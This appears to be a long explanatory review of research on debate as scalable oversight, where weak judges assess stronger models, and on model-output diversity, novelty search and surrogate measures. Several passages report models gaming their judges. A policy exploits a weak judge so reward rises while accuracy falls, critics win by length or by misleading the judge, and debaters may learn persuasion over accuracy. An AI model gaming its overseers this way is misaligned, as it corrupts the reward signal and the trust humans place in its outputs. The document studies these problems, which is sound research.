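Discussion affects how much one can learn from the agents' agreement, even if it leaves accuracy unchanged. Batra and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with three small open models. Three copies of the same model debated each question for three rounds. In a comparison condition, each copy reconsidered its own answer for three rounds without seeing the others'.

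Debate beat the first-round vote by 1.2 percentage points for two of the models and by a statistically inconclusive 0.5 points for the third. But all three copies agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after separate reconsideration, by 3.1 to 7.4 points. When the copies started split two to one and ended up agreeing, they chose the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

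Batra and colleagues express this loss of independence as an effective number of voters. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' being right or wrong, three agents are worth

3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0 they are worth three, with ρ = 0.5 they are worth 1.5, and with ρ = 1 they are worth one. On questions where the copies had first disagreed, twelve rounds of debate left them worth between 1.02 and 1.07 voters. Copies that had reconsidered separately were still worth 1.70 to 2.10.

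The written arguments can make this agreement look better founded than it is. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning of their own. Among the agents that went on to change their minds, 49% to 65% already gave their eventual answer at this point, against 13% to 35% in the comparison condition. Many of the reasons in a debate transcript may therefore come after the decision they appear to support. The messages still influenced the agents, and in the largest of the three models, the other agents' reasoning had about twice as much influence as their bare answers.

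These models have only 8 to 10 billion parameters, and every question had either fixed options or a numerical answer. Larger models may resist one another's errors better, and nobody has measured this effect in comments on papers. But if it does occur there, an editor should not count a complaint that three agents share after a discussion as three separate complaints. The reports the agents wrote before reading one another's would be better evidence, and they take much less computation to produce.

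## A weaker judge who hears two models argue

When models discuss a question to reach agreement, their average belief in the right answer tends not to change. Adversarial debate instead rewards each model for exposing the other's mistakes. Researchers hope people can use it to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

### How a judge can catch a lie it could not find

Irving and colleagues use the counting of primes to show how an opponent could help a weaker judge. Suppose a model claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge can't tell that this is wrong without testing the numbers. In a debate, the model has to give separate counts for 1–50 and 51–100, say 15 and 11. The opponent points to the second count, which should be 10, and the model has to split that range too. After six or seven splits, the two disagree about a single number, such as 91. The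 judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and knows that the model was wrong to count it as prime. For primes up to a billion, this would take about 30 splits.

The argument rests on four premises:

1. The opponent can find the flaw.
2. The opponent does better by exposing it than by keeping quiet or inventing a different one.
3. The two sides can narrow their dispute to something the judge can check now.
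4. The judge checks it and decides accordingly.

For work without an answer key, the third premise matters most. It holds for counting primes because a large count is the sum of smaller ones. The worth of a research plan has no such structure. Irving and colleagues worry about judgements that combine several lines of evidence, because a debate follows only one of them.

Predictions are harder still. Two debaters can check a long calculation, such as the count of primes, by repeatedly splitting it in half. But if chance affects each step, a dishonest debater can choose a series of plausible steps that leads to an unlikely result. For example, someone might argue that a new method will work, that another laboratory will adopt it, and so on through five steps. If each step has a 70% chance of following from the last, all five have only a 17% chance of happening, but the opponent can't point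 to a false step. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

Their first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw six pixels of each picture and named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when those pixels were chosen at random. In the debate version, two programs took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The true digit won for 88.9% of the pictures. Neither program could fake a pixel, so the third premise held by design.

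### Debates about a story the judge could not read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debates in ordinary language. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't see the story, but a program marked every quotation that matched the text exactly, and Khan and colleagues told the judge to trust only the marked quotations.

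Khan and colleagues found that model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after a debate and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without any help. They also tried consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. With consultancy, model judges were right 54% of the time and human judges 78%. More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. These results are good evidence that an opponent helps when the judge can verify quotations.

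But much of the benefit came from giving the judge information it lacked. Model judges that could read the story reached 92.5%. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covered nine tasks, including maths, logic and science questions on which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. On those questions, debate gave a weaker judge little or no advantage over answering alone. It did beat consultancy, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time.

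They also let the stronger model choose which side to argue. With an opponent present, judges noticed far more often when the model had chosen wrongly, but they also doubted it more often when it was right.

### A proposer and a critic

Two years later, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found larger gains on tasks where the judge saw everything. One model, the proposer, wrote a program or solved a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of that model, the critic, decided whether it agreed and explained why. After two rounds of arguments, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution alone.

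Accuracy would be a misleading measure here. If the proposer is right 60.8% of the time, a judge that always agrees with it is 60.8% accurate without checking anything. Elasky and colleagues therefore calculated a score for each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect":

F1 = 2 × (times the judge gave this verdict and was right) / (times the judge gave it + times it was the right verdict)

Averaging the two scores gives a measure called macro-F1. The judge that always agrees scores about 0.756 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only about 0.378.

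The critic improved this measure by 0.07 to 0.16 in three of the five pairings of debaters and judge. In June 2026, the same researchers added three maths pairings to their forum post *when does debate help a weak judge*, and the critic helped in two of them. The table gives the updated scores.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Judge sees only the answer | Proposer defends it alone | Proposer and critic |
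|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
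| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Where the critic helped, it mostly led the judge to reject more wrong answers. In the three successful pairings on code and logic, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many right answers as before. This is useful for training, because a model is rewarded for every wrong answer the judge accepts.

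However, comparing debate with a proposer defending itself somewhat overstates the benefit of debate. In all three maths pairings, the judge did worse after hearing the defence than when it saw only the answer. With gpt-oss, adding the critic only reversed that loss. Developers normally show an LLM judge just the answer, and compared with that setup, the critic added about 0.05 or more in four of the eight pairings.

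Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions to explain why the pairings differed on code and logic. The critic has to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is unaided, and the judge has to check the critic's points instead of summarising them. All the models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so being better at checking was not enough by itself. Among the correct verdicts they reviewed from the gpt-oss code debates, the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of those reached without a critic and 16% to 31% of those reached with one. They call this explanation a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings.

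Even the successful judges may not have checked much. With the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it catches) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Harder questions explain some of that drop, but the researchers suspect that judges often just followed the critic. Following the critic raises scores as long as the critic is the better classifier, but it doesn't protect against a critic that is mistaken or dishonest.

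The critic was also free to agree with the proposer. In a comment on the post, Julian Michael, who has run earlier debate experiments, objected that this "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accept that their debates were not adversarial and plan to test the zero-sum version. They also found that later rebuttals added nothing to the critic's first statement. Their results therefore support asking for a competent second opinion, but are weaker evidence on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Earlier, in February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debates in which both sides chose their own answers did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to accept whichever argument sounded plausible.

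### Human judges and debate during training

People may gain more from a debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy made no significant difference.

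Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Human judges' accuracy of 57.6% is encouraging, but not far above guessing between two answers. Their improvement was not significant on a related question that the debate had not covered.

Debate could still be useful in training, where a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, even if it barely helps a judge on fixed answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on maths using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. With a critic trained alongside the model, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near that peak. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%,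 so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answer key.

In early runs, the critic won almost every debate by writing longer critiques, because the judge favoured length. A 150-word limit on critiques prevented this but left less room for subtle objections. A critic can also win by misleading the judge, so the rules of the game don't guarantee the second premise.

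In a 2026 forum post, *debate with self play best of n optimization*, Arcadia Alignment imitated training by having a weak judge select the best of up to 20 solutions. On programming problems, selecting from more solutions made the chosen ones less accurate until the group added a critic. Also selecting the most effective critiques made little further difference. The group worries that on hard-to-verify questions, models will learn to be compelling faster than they learn to be accurate.

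### One research proposal in a debate

These experiments used questions with known answers so that the researchers could check the judge's decisions. Elasky and colleagues chose code and logic for this reason, although they eventually want to judge work such as research ideas and experimental designs. They leave open whether their results carry over to such work. Bowkis and colleagues also consider it unclear whether debate works for research tasks that are hard to supervise.

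The main condition for the results to carry over is that the critic would have to be better than the judge at telling good proposals from bad ones. The judge would also have to be able to check the critic's points, and those points would have to matter to the proposal's worth. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage before relying on debate, but for proposals this requires records of how earlier ones turned out, so a developer without an outcome measure can't do it.

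Take the proposal for a classifier that reads a model's internal signals to catch dishonest answers. Suppose that the group plans to produce its dishonest examples by instructing the model to lie, to test the classifier on 40 new answers, half of them honest, and to count 60% accuracy as a success. A debate about it might include these claims:

| Claim | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| All the dishonest examples come from instructions to lie | A quotation from the proposal |
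| Guessing could easily reach 60% on this test | A calculation |
| Nobody has released equivalent software | A search, though it might miss something |
| The classifier will detect the instruction, not the lie | A small experiment |
| The classifier will fail on new kinds of question | The full three-month experiment |
| Other groups will need the recording software | Events over the next two years |

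Debate should work well for the first two claims. The critic quotes the relevant sentence, and the proposer can't deny it. The judge can then work out that someone guessing at random would get at least 24 of 40 answers (60%) right about 13% of the time. If the group used 400 answers, a guesser would get at least 60% right in fewer than one in 10,000 tests. A judge who had overlooked the flaw can therefore confirm that it exists and that using more answers fixes it.

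For the claim about detecting instructions, the quotation proves only that the classifier could learn the wrong thing, not that it will. Both debaters can argue fluently about the last two claims, but neither has any evidence to show the judge. In this example, the classifier fails but a second group needs the software. A judge that relied on the claims it could check might mark the proposal down for sound reasons and still miss most of its value.

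One remedy is to let debaters leave a question open. Irving and colleagues propose rewarding a debater who admits ignorance and shows that it is justified. For example, the proposer could argue that nobody yet knows who will need the software, and the critic could answer with evidence, such as an equivalent program that someone has already released. The reward has to be balanced, since debate is useless if "nobody can know" always wins. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges gave probabilities instead of a plain verdict, so they could express low confidence after an inconclusive debate. If those probabilities are well calibrated, debate can be useful even when it can't establish the answer.

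### Taking sides on open questions

Models may not express that uncertainty when they act as judges. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions on which people disagree or nobody knows the answer. They asked models to answer the questions directly, to judge two opposing answers, and to judge a debate. Each time, the models could choose a neutral option or a tie.

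On unsolved questions, such as whether parallel universes exist, Claude 3.5 Haiku was neutral 92% of the time when answering directly. It never called a tie when comparing two written answers, and did so 7% of the time after a debate. GPT-4o was neutral 80% of the time when answering directly, but called a tie 2% of the time when comparing answers and 27% of the time after a debate. The arguments seem to have had little influence on how often judges took sides, since GPT-4o called a tie in 33% to 40% of debates, averaged over all the questions, whichever of five models was arguing.

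There were exceptions, including the small model Llama 3.1 8B, which was neutral far more often after a debate than when answering puzzles about ambiguous language. The models also date from 2024, and part of the effect may come from the task, because a judge comparing two essays can prefer the better-written one without believing that it has settled whether parallel universes exist. In training, though, the preferred answer would earn the reward whether or not the judge was convinced, and the model would learn to take that side.

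The best argument for debating such work is that the objections can be useful even if the verdict isn't. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic might expose a hidden causal assumption in a proposal, or another explanation for an experiment's intended result. This seems right for flaws already present, such as the missing dataset in one of the 43 research ideas. After such a debate, the group with the classifier could enlarge its test and find examples of dishonesty that don't come from instructions to lie.

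None of this requires the judge to predict whether the project will succeed. A single critique may be enough, since it gave nearly all the benefit of a full debate on code and logic. The researchers can check each objection themselves and discard the bad ones. They can also record the claims that nobody could settle, with the probability each side gave, and compare them with the results three months and two years later.

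## Stories, pictures and ideas whose worth depends on the rest of the collection

A debate can expose flaws in a proposal, but it usually covers one proposal at a time. A magazine editor or a research funder needs a good collection, and the ten items with the highest individual scores may not make one. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas, notes that innovation managers typically try to design a portfolio of ideas instead of just picking individual ones.

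### What one more item adds

As with the recording software in the earlier example, what a new item y adds to a collection S is the collection's worth v with the item, minus its worth without it. This is the item's marginal contribution:

v(S with y) − v(S)

A judge that reads only y can't compute how much y adds to the collection S. Suppose y is a research idea with a 20% chance of solving a problem that only needs solving once. If S is empty, y adds 0.20 to the chance of a solution. If S already contains the same idea, y adds nothing. The judge has to give y the same score in both cases. If the cases seem equally likely, the best score is 0.10, which is off by 0.10 either way.

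The problem gets worse when someone uses such scores to choose a whole set. Ten copies of this idea succeed or fail together, so the set has a 20% chance of success. Ten independent ideas with a 10% chance each give a chance of

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.651

that at least one succeeds, or 65.1%. Judged item by item, every copy scores 0.20 and every independent idea 0.10, so the judge prefers the set that is less than a third as likely to work. One copy of the stronger idea with nine of the weaker ones would be better than either set, at 69.0%.

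Judging items one at a time works well when the value of a collection is the sum of the values of its items. Ten schools that each need a maths worksheet lose little by all using the same good one. Judging this way fails when a second good item adds little to the first, as with solutions to one problem or stories in one magazine.

### Better stories that were more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some wrote unaided, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated six stories each, without knowing which writers had been offered AI ideas.

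Stories by writers who could get five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than unaided stories. The usefulness score included the chance that a publisher would develop the story into a book. Writers who had done poorly on a creativity test gained the most, and the most creative writers gained little.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured how close each story's meaning was to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one idea raised this similarity by 0.87 points and access to five raised it by 0.72. The unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases amount to 10.7% and 8.9% of that range.

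Readers found individual stories written with AI help more novel, but the stories as a group were less varied. The raters were people, so human judges can miss this loss of variety too. Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but together they produce a narrower range of stories. Rating stories one at a time can't reveal the loss, so someone has to compare them with one another.

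### How similar different models' answers are

Using several models may not restore much variety, because different models often give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests, and they report detailed results for 25 models. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

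These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers to the same request normally are. Jiang and colleagues gave only the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison, with pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Ordinary pairs of answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

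Schaeffer and colleagues also noted the lack of a human baseline. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) provides some of the missing data, reporting an average similarity of 0.657 between answers from different people, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.857 between answers from the same model. Switching models therefore recovers some variety, but not all. The human figure comes from only about three writers per request.

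Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, had larger human samples, including 95 people who wrote 659 slogans for a smartphone. If κ_A is the average similarity between a model's answers and κ_H the average between people's, their measure of relative variety is

ρ = (1 − κ_A) / (1 − κ_H)

A model with ρ = 1 produces work as varied as people's. All three models tested scored below 1 on slogans, short stories and unusual uses for everyday objects. GPT-5.4 scored 0.18 on slogans.

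Part of the gap came from wording. For object uses, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ρ was 0.31 when Azad and Baten compared the meaning of whole answers, but 0.72 when they counted only how often two answers proposed the same use. The models could also do better with different prompts. Giving GPT-5.4 a mixture of 32 personalities raised its ρ for slogans to about 0.93.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt can increase the variety of ideas less than similarity-based measures suggest. When the models were told to write as a poet known for startling imagery, their answers became much more varied by those measures, but the effective number of distinct ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not a statistically significant change.

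### Judges that pick a winner where people disagree

Training a model on scores from LLM judges may make its answers more alike. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with scores from language models, including LLM judges. The models' scores tracked human opinion less well among answers that people rated about equally and among answers they disagreed about.

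Some of this drop would occur with any judge, because small errors lower correlations more when the answers are all of similar quality. An average of 25 ratings is also less precise when the raters disagree. Still, Jiang and colleagues identify a real danger, because training can amplify even a small bias in the judge. A story that half the readers love could disappear from the model's output if the judge slightly prefers another.

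### Research ideas of the same few kinds

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) looked for the same narrowing in research ideas in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. They took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences and identified four to eight earlier works behind each. Nine models then read the titles and abstracts of those earlier works, and each proposed an idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also sorted all the ideas by why the research was needed and how it would proceed.

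| | Published papers | Ideas from the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by a need to connect separate work | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
| Method mainly combines or unifies existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |

People proposed specific changes to existing methods more often than the models did. "Replace" was the main action in 9.1% of the human ideas and 0.9% of those from the two models that Chen and colleagues examined in detail. The imbalance grew when a model reasoned at length before answering, and the share of Qwen3-8B's ideas that aimed to connect separate work rose from 49.7% to 71.1%.

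A judge reading one idea at a time might miss a flaw in the collection. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas scored slightly better than the published human ones for identifying a precise problem and avoiding boilerplate, but more than a third of them would have needed a different kind of motivation to match the mix of motivations in the human ones.

That mix may not be ideal, and it came from thousands of research teams whose papers had passed peer review. A single research group would probably have a narrower range too. But all nine models favored proposals to connect one body of work with another, so a funder who asked each of them for ideas would still get many proposals of that kind.

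### Pictures that nobody was trying to make

Variety can also matter because of what it leads to. The best-known evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website launched in 2008 where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images, chose the most appealing, and got a new set of variations on it. After repeating this, the user could publish the result, and others could start from it. The computer scientist Stanley, who worked on the project, counted almost 10,000 images by over 1,000 users in seven years.

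Each picture came from a small neural network that took the position of a point and returned its brightness. The site varied a picture by randomly changing the network's connections or adding new parts. Users went from simple patterns to recognisable butterflies, cars and faces, usually without planning to. A picture of a skull emerged after 74 generations, and its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

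Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether a computer could breed such pictures on purpose. They used Picbreeder's method of varying images but replaced the users with a score for resemblance to a target picture. They ran 20 searches for each of six pictures, with 150 images per generation instead of Picbreeder's 15, and up to 30,000 generations per search.

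| Target | Generations users had needed | Successful searches out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The one successful search for the eye took 4,840 generations. The original eye's early ancestors looked nothing like an eye, so a search that selected for resemblance would have discarded them. Woolley and Stanley argue that measuring resemblance more accurately would only have strengthened the case for discarding them.

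Joel Lehman and Stanley conclude from results like these that the intermediate steps to an ambitious goal, which they call stepping stones, often don't resemble it, and that nobody knows in advance what they are. A score for progress towards the goal can therefore lead a search away from it. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious the goal, the less guidance such a score gives. It may then be better to ignore the goal and collect things that are new or interesting in themselves.

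In *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), they describe a method of doing this called novelty search. It scores each result x by its average distance from the k most similar results:

novelty(x) = (d_1 + … + d_k) / k

A robot in a maze may get stuck in a dead end next to the exit if it earns points for reducing its straight-line distance to the exit. If it earns points for reaching new places instead, it will eventually leave the dead end and try another route. Woolley and Stanley report that novelty search solved such misleading mazes more often and faster than a search for the exit.

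### Most odd pictures lead nowhere

This argument is based on the ancestors of successes. Most strange-looking pictures never lead to anything like the skull, so a rule to keep everything strange would mostly preserve rubbish. Picbreeder's users didn't follow such a rule. If they chose one image in each of the skull's 74 generations, they saw about 1,100 images and rejected 14 of every 15.

Picbreeder's users were in effect giving instant feedback too, and it worked. They judged whether a picture was appealing rather than whether it was on the way to a skull. Picbreeder is therefore evidence against using resemblance to a distant goal as an instant score, and modest evidence for using the interest of many people with different tastes.

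Later experiments also qualify the 2011 result. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran et al., 2026) cites two. In one, searches for Picbreeder images improved when they also preserved good examples of many different kinds. In the other, gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, reproduced the images well once the network's structure was fixed. Aiming directly at a picture can therefore sometimes work, but these methods need the finished picture as a target, and someone looking for a new scientific theory has no comparable target.

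The time lost to a wrong guess also matters. A Picbreeder user could discard a picture after a few seconds, but researchers in the execution study spent about a hundred hours on each idea. They don't have time to try every idea that looks unusual, so they still need some way to tell which ones are promising.

### Rewarding a model for being different

A developer can at least let the score depend on more than one item. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, did this during training. For each request, the model wrote eight answers, and a second model decided which of them said essentially the same thing. The reward was

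reward = quality × (share of the other answers that are different)

For example, if two of four jokes about programming use the same pun, each of them differs from only two of the other three jokes, so its quality score is multiplied by 2/3. The other two jokes keep their full scores.

Training a small Llama model on quality alone reduced its average number of distinct answers on a benchmark from 5.28 to 2.08, while training with the new reward gave 5.49. A model judge also gave the new version a higher win rate, 55.2% compared with 48.7% for the version trained on quality alone. That is another instant judgement, but the method also produced more correct answers on maths contests, where answers were checked against answer keys.

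Before training, a larger Llama model recommended Amazon all four times it was asked for one shop to try first for a leather wallet. After training, it recommended Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, so people who use the same model are less likely to get identical advice.

The reward still only roughly approximates marginal contribution. In a group with two copies of the 20% idea and eight different 10% ideas, each copy earns 0.20 × 8/9, or about 0.18, well above the others' 0.10, although the second copy adds nothing. In a group of ten copies, all ten earn zero, although one of them is worth having. The reward also compares an answer only with others in the same group, so a lighthouse story would score the same even if a magazine had already published ten.

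*IDEAFix* (2026) found a similar limit in prompts that ask for originality. Some prompting strategies made individual ideas more novel, but different models still proposed similar solutions, which leaned heavily towards digital technology.

### Models in place of Picbreeder's users

Lehman and Stanley's argument suggests using a model judge to pick out whatever looks interesting instead. Earle and colleagues tried this by rebuilding Picbreeder and replacing its users with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session, the model was shown 100 published images, including highly rated, recent and random ones. It chose one to start from, bred it for 20 generations, and published one result with a title. Fresh copies of the model rated the images. Earle and colleagues ran each experiment for 2,000 sessions and repeated it six times.

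| Who chose the images | Recognisable objects | Visual variety | Balance of the family tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picbreeder's human users | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.363 |
| Gemini | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.235 |
| Gemini, with 25% random choices | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.249 |
| Gemini, with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.476 |
| Random choice throughout | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.540 |

Higher numbers mean more recognisable objects, more variety and a more even spread of descendants. Working alone, Gemini produced more recognisable pictures than random choice did, but hardly any more variety. It kept returning to the same pictures and published dozens of slight variations on a fox or a fishbone. Human users made larger jumps. One human lineage went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while Gemini reached a car through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament.

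Making a quarter of the choices at random increased variety with little downside, but more randomness made the pictures less recognisable. This supports the objection that oddity alone isn't enough. Letting the model see its whole session and asking it to explain what was new about each image didn't clearly improve on the standard setup.

Giving Gemini 1,000 different personalities helped most. By a measure based on captions, the resulting collection was slightly more varied than the human one. But 10% to 20% of it was noisy, mostly grey patterns that meant nothing to the researchers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also written the captions and apparently described each pattern differently, so a score for variety can be hacked too.

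Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and focused more on perfecting particular images, so better models alone may not solve the problem. The comparison put the models at a slight disadvantage, since one model with invented personalities had to stand in for more than a thousand people. For the same reason, it is better evidence about relying on a single judge than about what a varied group of judges could do.

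### What other people will build

Even a judge that sees the whole collection sees it only as it is today. Let S_T be everything that exists at some later time T, and let D be the works in it that exist only because of y. What y has then contributed is

v(S_T) − v(S_T without y and D)

One of the skull's ancestors was a crescent-like picture, and D for that picture includes the skull. When the crescent was published, D was empty, and its later contents depended on people who had not yet seen the picture. The same is true of the software that a second research group needed after the first group's classifier had failed.

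A judge could learn what kinds of work people tend to build on. Picbreeder's records include the full ancestry of 9,758 published images, so a model could look for features shared by the images people built on most. But people could build only on images they found, and the site's front page displayed the top-rated and most-branched ones, so the model would partly learn what the site had promoted. A model trained on early records would also miss work that people build on only later, like the novel papers that took years to overtake ordinary ones in citations.

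When something is easy to keep, nobody needs to predict whether others will build on it. Picbreeder stored whatever its users published, so the crescent was still available when someone wanted to start from it. The first research group could likewise release its software after some tidying up. But a funder who can pay for only one of two projects has to guess which one other people will build on.

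## How to test each method against later results

Each of the main cases so far compares an instant score with a later or outside measure. In some cases people only observed the score, and in others they also used a model or program to try to raise it.

| Case | Instant score | Outcome measure | Did they agree? | Observed or also optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-refinement of college essays (Pan and colleagues) | Marks from the judge in the loop | Marks from human readers | At first, then less (GPT-3.5) | Optimised by rewriting |
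| Shopping advice (Liang and colleagues) | Customers' immediate ratings | Worth of the purchase | No | Optimised by training |
| AI tutoring (Bastani and colleagues) | Practice scores | Exam without AI | No | Observed |
| Research proposals (Si and colleagues) | Experts' scores before the experiments | Experts' scores afterwards | Barely | Observed |
| Pairs of research methods (Wen and colleagues) | Forecasts by a model trained on past results | Benchmark results | In 77% of pairs | Observed |
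| Research ideas (Jiang) | A model judge's ratings | Resemblance to successful later papers | No | Observed |
| Conference submissions (Huang and Zhou) | Model and human review scores | Citations over 17 months | Partly | Observed |
| Stories and research plans (Ye and Benton) | A small model judge's scores | A stronger model's scores | At first | Optimised by training |
| Multi-agent debate on economics papers (Havranek and Irsova) | AI judges' rankings of reports | Authors' rankings | Often the reverse | Observed |
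| Adversarial debate on maths (Kenton and colleagues) | A weaker judge's verdicts | Answer key | Better with a critic than without | Optimised by training |
| Short stories (Doshi and Hauser) | Readers' ratings of single stories | Variety of the whole group | No | Observed |
| Bred pictures (Woolley and Stanley) | Resemblance to a target | Reaching the target | Mostly for simple targets | Optimised by selection |

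In four of the five cases where the score was optimised, it became a poor predictor of the outcome. The exception is debate training, where a critic trained alongside the model kept accuracy near its peak. But optimisation can't explain every failure, because the tutor wasn't trained on practice scores and the story writers weren't trained on readers' ratings.

The judges with the most information agreed most closely with the outcome measures. Wen and colleagues' forecaster had learned from thousands of earlier results, and the human reviewers of conference papers read finished work. The outcome measures also vary in quality. Exams, benchmark results and answer keys don't depend on anyone's opinion of the work, but the authors' rankings, the human essay marks and the stronger model's scores are themselves early opinions.

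### When an early measure can replace a late one

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A cancer drug trial may have to run for years to show whether patients live longer, so researchers often measure tumour size instead. They call such an early measure a surrogate.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a standard for surrogates. Let Z be the treatment, S the early measure and V the late outcome. As *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* explains, the treatment has to affect both S and V, V has to depend on S, and S has to account for the treatment's whole effect on V. The last condition is

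P(V | S, Z) = P(V | S)

This means that once we know someone's early measure, knowing which treatment they had doesn't improve our forecast. Practice scores in the Turkish school fail this condition. Students with GPT Base averaged about 0.42 in practice and 0.27 on the exam. A student who scored 0.42 in practice with only books and notes would very probably have scored higher than 0.27 on an exam with such similar problems, so knowing which tool a student had would improve the forecast considerably.

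A measure can also meet the standard for one treatment but not for another. For example, a rubric score might predict which human-written proposals succeed but not which model-written ones do. The clinical trial guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

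One way to get closer to the standard is to combine several early measures. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, do this with two sets of records. One comes from an experiment that recorded the treatment and the early measures but not the late outcome. The other contains the early measures and the outcome but not the treatment. From the second set, they estimate

index(s, x) = average V among people with early measures s and background x

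They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and compare the treated people with the untreated. Suppose that smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older records, the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra maths point and 1 percentage point higher for each extra reading point. The estimated effect on the graduation rate is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

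Athey and colleagues tried this on a job-training programme in California that had nine years of results. Employment, earnings and welfare records from the first six quarters were enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over the whole period, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate.

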